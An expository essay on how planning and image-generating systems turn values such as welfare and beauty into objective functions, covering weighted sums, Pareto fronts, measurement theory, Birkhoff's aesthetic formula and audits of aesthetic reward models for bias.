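# Ethical and Aesthetic Value as Objective Functions in Systems That Generate Plans

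## How a planning system turns a value into a number

A generative planning system is a computer program that produces many candidate plans, designs or policies and keeps those that score best. Architects use such programs to lay out buildings, delivery companies use them to match couriers with orders, and engineers use them to decide where to put material in a beam. Each program needs a way to rank its candidates, usually a single number that it tries to maximize or minimize.

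Weight, cost and travel time are easy to express as numbers. Fairness, beauty and what a plan will mean to those who live with it are harder to quantify, but the people who commission a plan may care about them too. Scoring rules exist for the beauty of images, the allocation of donor kidneys, tax schedules, wind farms, city streets and ancient monuments. Whether these rules capture the values they stand for is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. But a fair amount of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic, which is simple enough to explain first.

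### Generate, score, keep, repeat

The program makes a batch of candidates, scores them, discards the worst, and makes a new batch by altering or combining the rest. It repeats this until the scores stop improving or time runs out. In an evolutionary algorithm, a common version of this loop that imitates natural selection, each candidate is a string of numbers. For a city district, the string might hold the height of every building and the width of every street. After each round, the program replaces the lowest-scoring strings with the same number of new ones made from the highest-scoring.

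The objective function is the rule that assigns each candidate plan a number. Dynamo's *Objective Function*, a page from a primer on generative design software, says that to include a value, "you must be able to put a number to it". Designers can also set constraints, which are conditions a plan must meet to be considered, however well it scores. The search reflects the designer's concerns only through the objective function and the constraints. If neither covers trees, the program will remove any tree whose removal raises the score.

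The designer decides whether a given concern becomes a constraint or a term in the score. The Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for automated planners, lets a user state preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty. A user might set a penalty of 5 for each violation of one preference and 7 for each violation of another, and have the planner minimise the total. Suppose the preference with the penalty of 7 is "do not demolish the chapel". A plan that demolishes the chapel and thereby avoids two violations of the other preference scores better, because it adds 7 to the total instead of 10. If the user had made preserving the chapel a constraint, the planner would have rejected any plan that demolished it, whatever other penalties that plan avoided.

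Speed also matters, because an evolutionary search may score many thousands of candidates, far more than a panel of residents could evaluate. So the designer usually scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value. For example, the amount of greenery in view might stand in for the beauty of a street. A reward model is a more elaborate proxy that developers train on human ratings or choices to predict how favorably people would judge an output they have never seen.

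### Four plans for one district

Suppose a program has produced four plans for a district, and each plan has a score out of ten for residents' welfare and another for beauty. The most common way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If w is the weight on welfare and the weights add up to one, the plan's overall score is w × welfare + (1 − w) × beauty.

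| Plan | Welfare | Beauty | Score at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score at weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but A ranks first with 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on beauty. B leads only when the weight on welfare is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 0.43 and 0.57. C leads below that range, and A leads above it. A council that says it cares about both welfare and beauty therefore gives the program very little guidance, since raising the weight on welfare from 0.55 to 0.60 changes which district gets built.

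People are not good at supplying these numbers. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026), of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, observes that decision makers tend to describe their preferences in context-dependent words, while the software requires precise parameters. Even a manager willing to name weights may find them hard to interpret, because the scales and units of the criteria also affect the result. Ceyhan's chatbot translates requests into weights or other settings, but it made mistakes in a trial on past courier orders, so users need to see the settings and be able to correct them.

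The weighted sum has a second problem, which better weights do not fix. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another. At weights of 0.7 for welfare and 0.3 for beauty, a three-point gain in welfare offsets a seven-point loss in beauty, which is how A wins despite a beauty score of 2. If the council finds that score intolerable, it can add a constraint. A minimum beauty score of 4 rules out A, and B then leads at the same weights.

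A priority order ranks the values themselves, and a lower value counts only when plans tie on all the higher ones. If beauty ranks first, C wins with its beauty score of 9. No other plan ties with it, so welfare isn't considered, and C would win even if its welfare score were zero.

A planning system can also keep the scores separate and identify the plans on the Pareto front. Ceyhan defines a plan as being on the front if no other available plan is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plan D is not on the front, because B scores better on both criteria. The other three plans are, and the front gives no way to choose among them.

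If contaminated land rules out B, no remaining plan beats D on both counts, so D joins A and C on the front. D is now the only balanced plan, but no set of weights selects it. For any weight w on welfare, A scores 2 + 7w, C scores 9 − 7w, and D scores 5. The scores of A and C always average 5.5, so at least one of them is always higher than D's.

Optimisation researchers call a plan like D unsupported, and the problem is general. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), on the design of structures, sets out the theorems. If every weight is positive, the winner of a weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front. Conversely, every point on the front wins under some choice of weights if the set of attainable scores, together with everything worse than them, is convex, which means roughly that its edge has no dents. In many applications the edge does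 have dents, like the one between A and C where D sits, and no choice of weights can reach those parts of the front. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) reports the same limit for programs that generate trajectories for moving machines.

Scoring rules other than a weighted sum can select D. If the planner requires a beauty score of at least 4 and maximises welfare, D beats C by 5 to 2. The planner can also choose the plan whose largest shortfall from the best available score is smallest. A falls 7 short on beauty and C falls 7 short on welfare, but D falls only 4 short on either. The motion-planning paper describes a weighted rule of this type, which avoids the dent problem but still yields only one plan for each choice of weights. Multiplying the two scores also selects D, with 25 against 18 for both A and C. A committee that keeps getting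 A or C from a weighted sum would be wrong to infer that no compromise is worth having, because D is ruled out by the adding of the scores.

### When a ranking can be a number at all

The discussion so far has taken the scores as given. Suppose instead that the council has only comparisons of the form "this plan is at least as good as that one." When can we assign each plan a single number that reproduces those comparisons?

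The comparisons must be complete, meaning that for any two plans, one is at least as good as the other. They must also be transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For a finite list of plans, these two conditions are enough to assign numbers that match the comparisons. The system can rank the plans and number them from the bottom, giving tied plans the same number.

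Both conditions can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Sometimes more thought or information would settle the comparison, but in other cases nothing would, often because the two values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both without misrepresenting at least one.

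Transitivity can also fail. Suppose someone who takes coffee black compares a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. They can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they find each as good as the next, yet they clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also form a cycle. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each pair, the other two colours look equally good. Candidate plans often differ noticeably on one criterion at a time in the same way, so a program that replaced its current plan whenever it found a preferred one could cycle through three plans for ever.

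The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences can be exploited. A stamp collector who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp can end up, after three swaps, with the original stamp and 30 cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument assumes every preferred swap is worth some sum of money. Someone who denies that beauty can be traded off against money can reject that assumption.

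When criteria vary continuously, as floor area and hours of sunlight do, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that numbers can represent a ranking of plans. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that they can, under mild assumptions about the range of options, if the ranking is also continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever X is better than Y, every plan close enough to X is also better than every plan close enough to Y. Economists call a rule that assigns such numbers a utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found finance textbooks asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee one.

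A strict priority order is the standard example of a complete ordering that no numerical function represents. Suppes (1955) cites it in *Decision Processes*, a review of the volume that carried Debreu's paper. Under such an order, no amount of the second good can make up for any loss of the first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Preferences*), and continuity fails. If beauty has priority over welfare, then of two equally beautiful plans, the one with more welfare is better, but even the smallest loss of beauty would make it the worse plan.

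No function that assigns each plan a number can represent strict priority to beauty when beauty is measured on a continuous scale. Suppose a function U did. At any level of beauty, take two plans, one with welfare 0 and one with welfare 1. U must give the second plan a higher value, and some fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) lies in the gap between the two values. The gaps for different levels of beauty cannot overlap, because every plan at a higher level outranks every plan at a lower one. Each level of beauty therefore has a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so U cannot exist.

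This should not worry a programmer much. For the four district plans, 100 × beauty + welfare gives 902 for C, 606 for B, 505 for D and 209 for A, which matches the priority order. If a program stores scores to a fixed number of decimal places, a large enough weight always exists. The program can also compare plans on beauty first and use welfare only to break ties. But Debreu's result does rule out treating strict priority as a very steep rate of exchange between beauty and welfare. Strict priority has no exchange rate, so a designer who uses a weight of 100 has introduced one.

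### What the numbers permit

Numbers that give the right order may still be unsuitable for arithmetic. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types, still used today, according to how far one can change the numbers without losing what they record. Nominal numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that keeps the order. An interval scale also records equal differences, but its zero is set by convention. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

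Mohs' scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, with a mineral getting a higher number if it scratches the ones below it. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) notes that later tests found a larger difference in hardness between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Opinion surveys are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* remarks that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

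This difference can change which district plan is chosen. If the beauty scores are only ordinal, 1, 3, 4 and 10 record the same judgements as 2, 5, 6 and 9. But with the new scores in the equal-weights formula, C now wins with 6, while A and B get 5 each. The priority order and the Pareto front give the same results with either set of scores, because they use only the order.

A weighted sum needs interval scales, and its weights depend on the units used. If beauty is rescored out of 100 and the weights stay equal, C beats B by 46 to 33. A designer who switches from adding to multiplying to rescue a plan like D also implicitly assumes that beauty has a true zero. With all four plans and the original scores, B has the highest product, at 36. Adding 10 to every beauty score, which an interval scale allows, puts A ahead of B by 108 to 96.

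Norman Campbell, an English physicist, thought even Stevens's scales were too permissive. In Reese's account of Campbell's view, measurement needs a law for putting things in order and a law for adding them by a physical operation that behaves like addition. Rods laid end to end and weights heaped on one pan of a balance satisfy both. Campbell allowed that some quantities, such as density, can be measured indirectly through other quantities that do add. Beauty seems impossible to measure either way. Joining two equally beautiful streets makes a longer street, but there is no reason to call it twice as beautiful, and no known law ties its beauty to its length and width.

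A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued over this from 1932 to 1940, using loudness as its test case, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens replied that physical addition is not essential even for measuring weight. With three suitably built balances, one could make a full set of standard weights without putting two in the same pan. On this view, any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement of some kind. Almost any beauty score would therefore qualify, so qualifying is little reason to trust a score. Stevens accepted that a measurement is no better than the procedure behind it.

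In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to build additive scales by observing the joint effect of two attributes, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as conjoint measurement. It suits planning rather well because people only have to compare whole districts that differ in both welfare and beauty, without adding up units of beauty. If their trade-offs are consistent enough, one can construct a scale for each attribute so that the sum of the two reproduces the comparisons.

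A theorem that Debreu published in 1960 shows that a sum of separate scores for three or more criteria can represent people's preferences only if the way they trade some criteria against each other does not depend on the level of the rest. A designer can test whether this condition holds. Suppose residents would give up some beauty for more floor space in a quiet district but would refuse the same exchange in a noisy one. Then no weighted sum of separate scores for beauty, space and quiet can represent their preferences. The theorem seems the best available answer to Campbell, since a planner compares whole plans anyway. But whether the condition holds depends on the people concerned, and a designer who adds up scores without checking is only assuming that the sum fits their preferences.

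### Recording, tracking and optimising

People who argue about whether one can "measure beauty" are often arguing about different questions. One is whether we can record people's judgements as numbers. That depends on the conditions just described, and a survey can largely settle it. If residents compare districts consistently, some scale fits their answers.

The scale may not measure beauty even if residents' judgements are perfectly consistent, because they could be responding to how familiar or expensive a street looks. This is less of a problem if beauty is whatever people judge to be beautiful, but the same person may judge a street differently after seeing a computer rendering for ten seconds than after ten years in the finished street. The designer has to decide which judgement the number should predict.

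A score that tracks beauty well across existing districts may still fail when a planning system optimises it, because a search for the highest scores also finds the plans that the score overrates. Many measures become unreliable once someone optimises them. Other objections don't concern accuracy, such as who gets to set the weights and whether a chapel should be traded for other benefits at all. A council could instead use a score only to discard the ugliest tenth of the proposals and let residents choose among the rest, which would require the score to be only roughly right at the bottom of the range.

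## Birkhoff's formula for beauty

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff (1884–1944), best known for his work on dynamical systems, became interested in the structure of beauty while listening to music. He thought much of its pleasure came from the pattern of the notes, and he looked for a simple formula to capture it. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) he proposed M = O/C, where O is the order in an object, C is its complexity and M is its aesthetic measure. He applied the formula to polygons, vases, melodies and poetry. He had no computer to search for objects with high scores, but M has the form of an objective function.

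Birkhoff divided order by complexity because he thought that perceiving an object takes effort, and that a complex object takes more. In his psychological account, a feeling of value rewards this effort when the viewer finds some harmony or symmetry. M is therefore roughly the reward per unit of effort. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, reports a common objection that such a ratio measures aesthetic efficiency more than aesthetic quality.

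Birkhoff believed the ratio applied to every art, but that each narrow class of objects needed its own definitions of order and complexity. For polygons, he considered only shapes of similar size that could serve as tiles, and he ignored colour, material and the viewer's education. He also left out usefulness and anything else a shape might bring to mind, because he wanted the score to depend on form alone.

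### Scoring a square and a crooked tile

For a polygon, M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C. Douchová gives the rules for each term:

- C is the number of straight lines that contain the polygon's edges. A six-pointed star has twelve edges, but they lie on six lines, so C is 6.
- V is 1 if the figure has mirror symmetry about a vertical axis, and 0 if not.
- E stands for balance. It is 1 if the figure's centre lies between the vertical lines through its extreme points and at least a sixth of its width from each. It is 0 if the centre is closer to one of the lines, and −1 otherwise.
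- R stands for rotational symmetry. If the figure looks the same after each of q equal turns that make a full circle, R is q/2, up to a maximum of 3. This requires the figure, or in some cases the outline around it, to have vertical symmetry as well. Without that, R is 1 for an even q and 0 for an odd one.
- HV is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 if the edges fit a grid more loosely, as a diamond's do, and 0 otherwise.
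- F is a penalty for faults. Birkhoff set seven conditions. For example, no angle may be smaller than 20 degrees, the edges may not run in more than two types of direction (counting horizontal and vertical as one), and V and R may not both be zero. F is 1 if the figure breaks one condition and 2 if it breaks more.

An upright square gets 1 for V, 1 for E, 2 for R and 2 for HV, with no penalty, so its order is 6. Its edges lie on four lines, so M is 6/4, or 1.5.

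The four-sided tile with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (5, 4) and (1, 3) is an irregular figure. It has no symmetry, so V and R are 0. Its four edges run in four different directions and fit no grid, so HV is also 0. Its centre is close to the middle of its width, so E is 1. It breaks at least two of the seven conditions, so F is 2. Its order is therefore −1, and M is −0.25.

| Figure | V | E | R | HV | F | O | C | M |
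|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Six-pointed star on a vertex | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Irregular tile | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −0.25 |

The square and the star have the same amount of order, and the star scores lower only because its edges lie on more lines.

Birkhoff calculated M for 90 polygons. The upright square scores highest, followed by the rectangle at 1.25, the equilateral triangle at 7/6 (about 1.17), and the diamond and the six-pointed star at 1. Science News gives 0.90 for a five-pointed star. Douchová shows why no polygon can score higher than the square. Order cannot exceed 7, so a figure with five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. No triangle scores more than 7/6, and four-sided figures other than squares, rectangles and diamonds score at most 0.5. Birkhoff called the result a "theorem",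 but warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

The values behind the ranking are fairly arbitrary. A square's rotational symmetry earns twice as much as its mirror symmetry because Birkhoff chose those numbers. The numerator, O, is a weighted sum with the weights already built in. Birkhoff also allowed that the true measure might be some unspecified function of O/C. That leaves little more than the order of the scores to test, so M is an ordinal scale at best.

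### Tests against people's preferences

Birkhoff compared M with his own judgements of beauty and reported good agreement. Within a few years psychologists began to test M on other people, usually by asking volunteers which shapes they liked. Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*, report that in 1941 Hans Eysenck found only low correlations between M and people's beauty ratings. Douchová reviewed experiments from the 1930s to 2013 and found none that confirmed the measure.

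Birkhoff's formula did no better with vases than with polygons. For vases, he counted how often the main dimensions stand in a ratio of 1:1 or 1:2. In an online experiment published in 2023, 60 people, most of them university students, rated 25 vase outlines that varied in width and curvature. The correlation between M and the average ratings was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. With only 25 vases, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance. M took only two values across the set, so it did not distinguish most of the vases from one another. A later version of the measure, which gives partial credit for ratios close to the ideal ones, had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings.

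Differences in taste do not seem to explain the formula's failure. In *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971), 179 British students rated 135 polygons and 131 other designs, and 115 Japanese students rated one set or the other. The two groups' average ratings correlated highly, which suggests that they shared preferences about simple shapes that a formula could try to predict.

Harold McWhinnie, who surveyed the experiments in 1968, pointed out that psychologists had asked what people prefer, whereas Birkhoff meant to describe the object itself. Douchová thinks the negative results need careful re-evaluation for this reason. Even if the experiments don't refute Birkhoff's theory, it is hard to see why a planning system should maximise M if M doesn't predict what people will like.

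Many of the formula's problems are in its denominator, complexity. Eysenck concluded in 1942 that order and complexity both add to beauty, which contradicts a formula that divides by complexity. The French information theorist Abraham Moles later replaced the ratio with a product, O × C, and redefined both terms using information theory. Even with Birkhoff's own counts, multiplying puts the star ahead of the square by 36 to 24. Counting lines may also be a poor way to measure complexity. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (Friedenberg and Bertamini, 2015), people shown eight-sided figures of about the same area preferred those with longer outlines, though Birkhoff's C would be much the same for all of them. Partial symmetry also made the figures more attractive, so his numerator, order, seems better supported.

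People don't always prefer more complex things either. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne predicted in 1971 that people would like intermediate complexity best, and *Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) found this in a large survey that used randomly generated abstract images. But Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, list studies in which liking rose steadily with complexity, as it did for snowflakes, and others in which people liked intermediate complexity least, as with some solid objects. Nadal and colleagues had 94 students rate 120 images and found that complexity affected ratings in only one of four groups of images, representational images that were not art, such as postcards and photographs. In that group, the average rating rose from 2.11 for simple images to 3.55 for complex ones, on a scale of 1 to 5.

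Nadal and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to the word "complexity", which covers the number and variety of elements, how hard they are to organise into a whole, and asymmetry, each of which may affect beauty differently. Van Geert and Wagemans report that people on average prefer an intermediate fractal dimension, a measure of how intricate a pattern is at every scale, but that some subgroups prefer higher values and others lower ones. A formula fitted to the average would suit neither kind of subgroup. In *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020), fractal dimension was a poor guide to one artist's ranking of his own images. The best of the measures tried was algorithmic complexity, which reflects how hard an image is to compress.

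### Using the measure to generate designs

George Stiny and James Gips connected evaluation to generation in *Algorithmic Aesthetics* (1978). They had earlier developed shape grammars, sets of rules for replacing one shape with another. A rule might replace a square with the same square plus a smaller one inside it, and applying the rule repeatedly builds up a picture. Their evaluation algorithm compares the length of the picture's description with the length of the rules that generate it, and gives a high score when the description is long and the rules are short. Complexity now raises the score if simple rules can generate it. A random scribble scores low because the rules for drawing it would be about as long as its description.

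Birkhoff's ratio is still in use, partly because it needs no data. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Homophony Music Performance* (2023) uses it to score musical performances because no collection of performances with listeners' ratings was available. When ratings are available, designers can train a model on them directly.

In *A walk through the latent space using computational aesthetics as a compass*, Sardenberg, Guatelli and Becker (2023) combined the two approaches. They trained an image-generating neural network on 3,891 pictures of architectural pavilions and had it produce 1,000 new ones. Two computer vision programs then divided each image into parts. MSER tends to pick out architectural elements, while SAM separates whole buildings from their surroundings. The researchers put the number of parts, the number of connections between them and the lengths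 of those connections into an adapted version of Birkhoff's formula, with weights calibrated to a particular audience. They also trained a second neural network to predict from the same kind of measurements how much that audience would like an image. The resulting map places similar images close together and shows each image's predicted appeal as height. The designer can filter the map for the highest-scoring images or browse the rest.

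The researchers compared the predictions with people's average ratings for six images, a very small sample. Accuracy was 78% with measurements from MSER, 61% with those from SAM and 95% with both. The MSER version gave its highest score, 7.61, to the image that people liked least, with an average rating of 3.0, so a system that kept only the top-scoring image would have kept that one.

### Sibley on "graceful"

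In his 1959 paper "Aesthetic Concepts", the philosopher Frank Sibley had given a reason to expect exceptions like this. Anyone with normal eyesight can tell whether something is square, pale or curved, but judging whether it is graceful, delicate or garish also takes taste. Sibley accepted that an object is graceful because of its non-aesthetic features, and that a small change to them can destroy the grace. But he argued that no list of such features, however long, guarantees that an object is graceful.

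Sibley reached this conclusion by comparing aesthetic words with others. "Square" has strict conditions, namely four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has looser ones. No single ability is essential, but it makes no sense to deny that someone with enough of the relevant abilities is intelligent. Sibley held that "delicate" lacks even these looser conditions. Pale colours and thin, curving lines count towards delicacy, yet a picture can have all of them and be merely insipid. Ordinary features can at most rule an aesthetic word out. For example, a picture entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

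This is a serious problem for a formula like Birkhoff's. His terms are features that anyone can check with a ruler, and figures with the same counts get the same score however different they look. Sibley's example also shows why adding up features tends to fail. Pale colour helps one picture and weakens another, so its contribution depends on the other features. Debreu's condition for adding separate scores rules out such dependence. The vase ratings also show this dependence. Among gently curved vases, people preferred the narrower ones, but among strongly curved vases the narrowest got low ratings because the curve pinched their necks nearly shut.

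A statistical predictor can avoid much of this problem because it needs only features that make a judgement more likely, not sufficient conditions, and it can include the ways those features affect one another. An equation that did so for width and curvature accounted for 96% of the variation in the vases' average ratings, though it had nine adjustable coefficients for 25 vases, so a close fit is not that surprising. Sibley's argument doesn't limit how often such a predictor can be right. Sibley could grant that someone without taste might guess well from typical features, while denying that this person sees the grace. A planning system doesn't need to see the grace if its guesses are good enough.

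But the system picks the objects with the highest predicted scores, and some of these will have all the features of a graceful object without being graceful, much as the MSER predictor gave its top score to the least liked pavilion. Sibley's argument is a good reason to have someone look at the top-scoring objects, though it doesn't show that beauty is impossible to predict.

### Recognising a new kind of value

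Even a perfect predictor of today's judgements might be useless for judging something new. In *Digits that are not*, Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) argue that the value of an object very different from everything before it may be hard to determine, and that an object whose value is obvious may not be genuinely new. They mention the first smartphone, which critics faulted for having no stylus. A program with a fixed scoring rule may produce surprising forms, but it can only seek the kind of value its designer chose at the start. Kazakçı and colleagues call this limit the "fitness function barrier", after the usual name for the objective function in an evolutionary algorithm.

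Birkhoff's formula illustrates the barrier. If people came to admire crooked tiles, no choice of positive weights could rank the irregular tile above the square, because it does no better on any term and both have a C of 4. Dropping the penalty F would raise the irregular tile's score only to 0.25. To put it ahead, someone would have to add a new term or reward what F now penalises.

The standard reply is that a system can revise its criteria during the search. Kazakçı and colleagues observe that, in practice, this means asking a person for feedback, so the system learns that person's preferences instead of developing its own. They consider this a shortcoming, but it matters less for a council planning a district, which presumably wants the system to follow residents' values.

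Their own experiment uses no score for beauty or usefulness. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They then gave it random noise and repeatedly fed its output back in until the image stopped changing. The results included families of similar symbols that could pass for digits in an unknown script. The process still applies a fixed criterion, because it favours images that the network can rebuild accurately. The system does not rank its new symbols, and Kazakçı and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully addressed how it could form preferences among them.

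For now, revising the criteria depends largely on people. Between meetings with residents, a program will discard any design whose merits the current formula doesn't measure. Keeping a few unusual designs despite their low scores, and showing them to residents, could help residents notice what the formula leaves out.

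## Image generators trained on aesthetic scores

The developers of image generators fit a scoring rule to people's ratings, whereas Birkhoff chose the terms and weights of his formula himself. Developers use the rule to select hundreds of millions of training pictures and to adjust the generators over hundreds or thousands of steps. Nobody has optimised an aesthetic score harder, and researchers have audited the results more closely than in any other field. Image generators therefore give the best evidence of what happens to such a score when a system tries to maximise it.

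### From ratings to a reward model

One of the simplest reward models for beauty is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the model predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, first converts each image into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to images with similar content. The predictor's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training finds the weights that bring the score closest to people's ratings. Unlike the terms in Birkhoff's measure of order, most of these numbers have no name, and nobody chose their weights. Schuhmann also tried more elaborate networks, some of which had slightly smaller errors, but kept the simple predictor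 because its top-ranked images looked best to him.

Other reward models learn from choices. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers trained three of them. For PickScore, visitors to a website typed a prompt and picked the better of two generated images. For ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), annotators ranked several images made from the same prompt. A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a score r and sets the probability that people choose A over B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). An image that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so the scores have no true zero.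 These models also take the prompt as input, and their scores mix an image's appeal with how well it fits the request.

### Filtering and steering

Developers can use a reward model to discard low-scoring pictures before they train a generator. Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion images with English captions from LAION-5B, a collection of links to pictures on the web. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, and only 625,000 at least 6.5. The team behind Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or more.

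Developers can also use an aesthetic score to get higher-scoring images from a trained generator without changing the generator itself. The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score. A second method, ReNO, adjusts the random noise that many generators turn into an image. Different noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so the program calculates which small changes to the noise would raise the score, makes them, and repeats.

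Reinforcement learning changes the generator by training it on scores for its own images. The generator produces a group of images for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. The LAION score remains a popular target. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses it as the main reward and checks for two known failures: images that score well but no longer fit the prompt, and a loss of variety.

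### Whose taste the LAION score records

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video to trace the predictor's training data to three sets of ratings.

| Dataset | Images | Mean ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Users of an English-language photography contest site |
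| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Most images in the two smaller sets have a rating from only one person, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. In the contests, voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, and themes with negative associations, such as fear, drew lower scores. In training, Schuhmann treated the contest ratings as comparable with the others and used only the average for each photograph. A photograph that divides voters can have the same average as one that they all find mediocre, and the AVA paper had reported that photographs on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional.

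Taylor and colleagues then took the 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5 and compared how often certain words appear in the captions of those above and below 6.5. Captions mentioning women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common above 6.5 than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. The images above 6.5 included 15,706 whose captions mention women, 102 with the word "gay" or "gays", and none with "non-binary". Captions are a rough guide to content, since people seldom note that someone in a picture is white. The 6.5 threshold is also much stricter than the 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used, so the audit does not establish how much of this skew reached their generator.

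The researchers also scored about 330,000 works of art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached 6.5, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55. No work from the museum's African, Oceanic, Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman collections reached the threshold. This may be partly because these collections hold many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor scores low whatever their origin. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5.

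The second collection, 81,444 mostly Western works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, shows more clearly which kinds of painting the predictor scores highly. The median score was 5.87 for realism and 4.96 for abstract expressionism. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or above, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty, and they urge developers to label such scores by what they measure. A photorealism score could help a council choose how to present a plan, but it would be an odd basis for deciding what to build.

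### When the user asks for an ugly picture

People sometimes want an image that most raters would dislike, such as a blurred photograph or a face in distress. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models can recognise when a prompt requires such an image. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each requested features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten version. Each reward model then scored both images against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model judged which image fitted better, and it agreed closely with human raters.

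BLIP, a network that matches images with text and has no training on preferences, gave the better-fitting image the higher score 96.5% of the time. CLIP did so 91.3% of the time, and PickScore 85.1%. The rates for successive versions of HPS were 83.5%, 56.5% and 38.1%, so the latest of the three, HPSv3, did worse than chance. The prompts can't have been too difficult, because the simpler networks usually ranked the images correctly.

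HPSv3's training data offer a likely explanation. Its developers accepted only annotators whose judgements matched those of professional artists at least 80% of the time, and kept only image pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. These filters reduce noise, but they also remove most evidence of unusual taste.

HPSv3 treats real art in much the same way. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional effects, and generated a clean image of each scene. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished generated images can reach 10 to 15.

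Generators tuned on these scores can fail to follow unusual requests. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator tuned on an HPS score and on CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its image fitted the unusual request no better than the image it had made from the ordinary caption.

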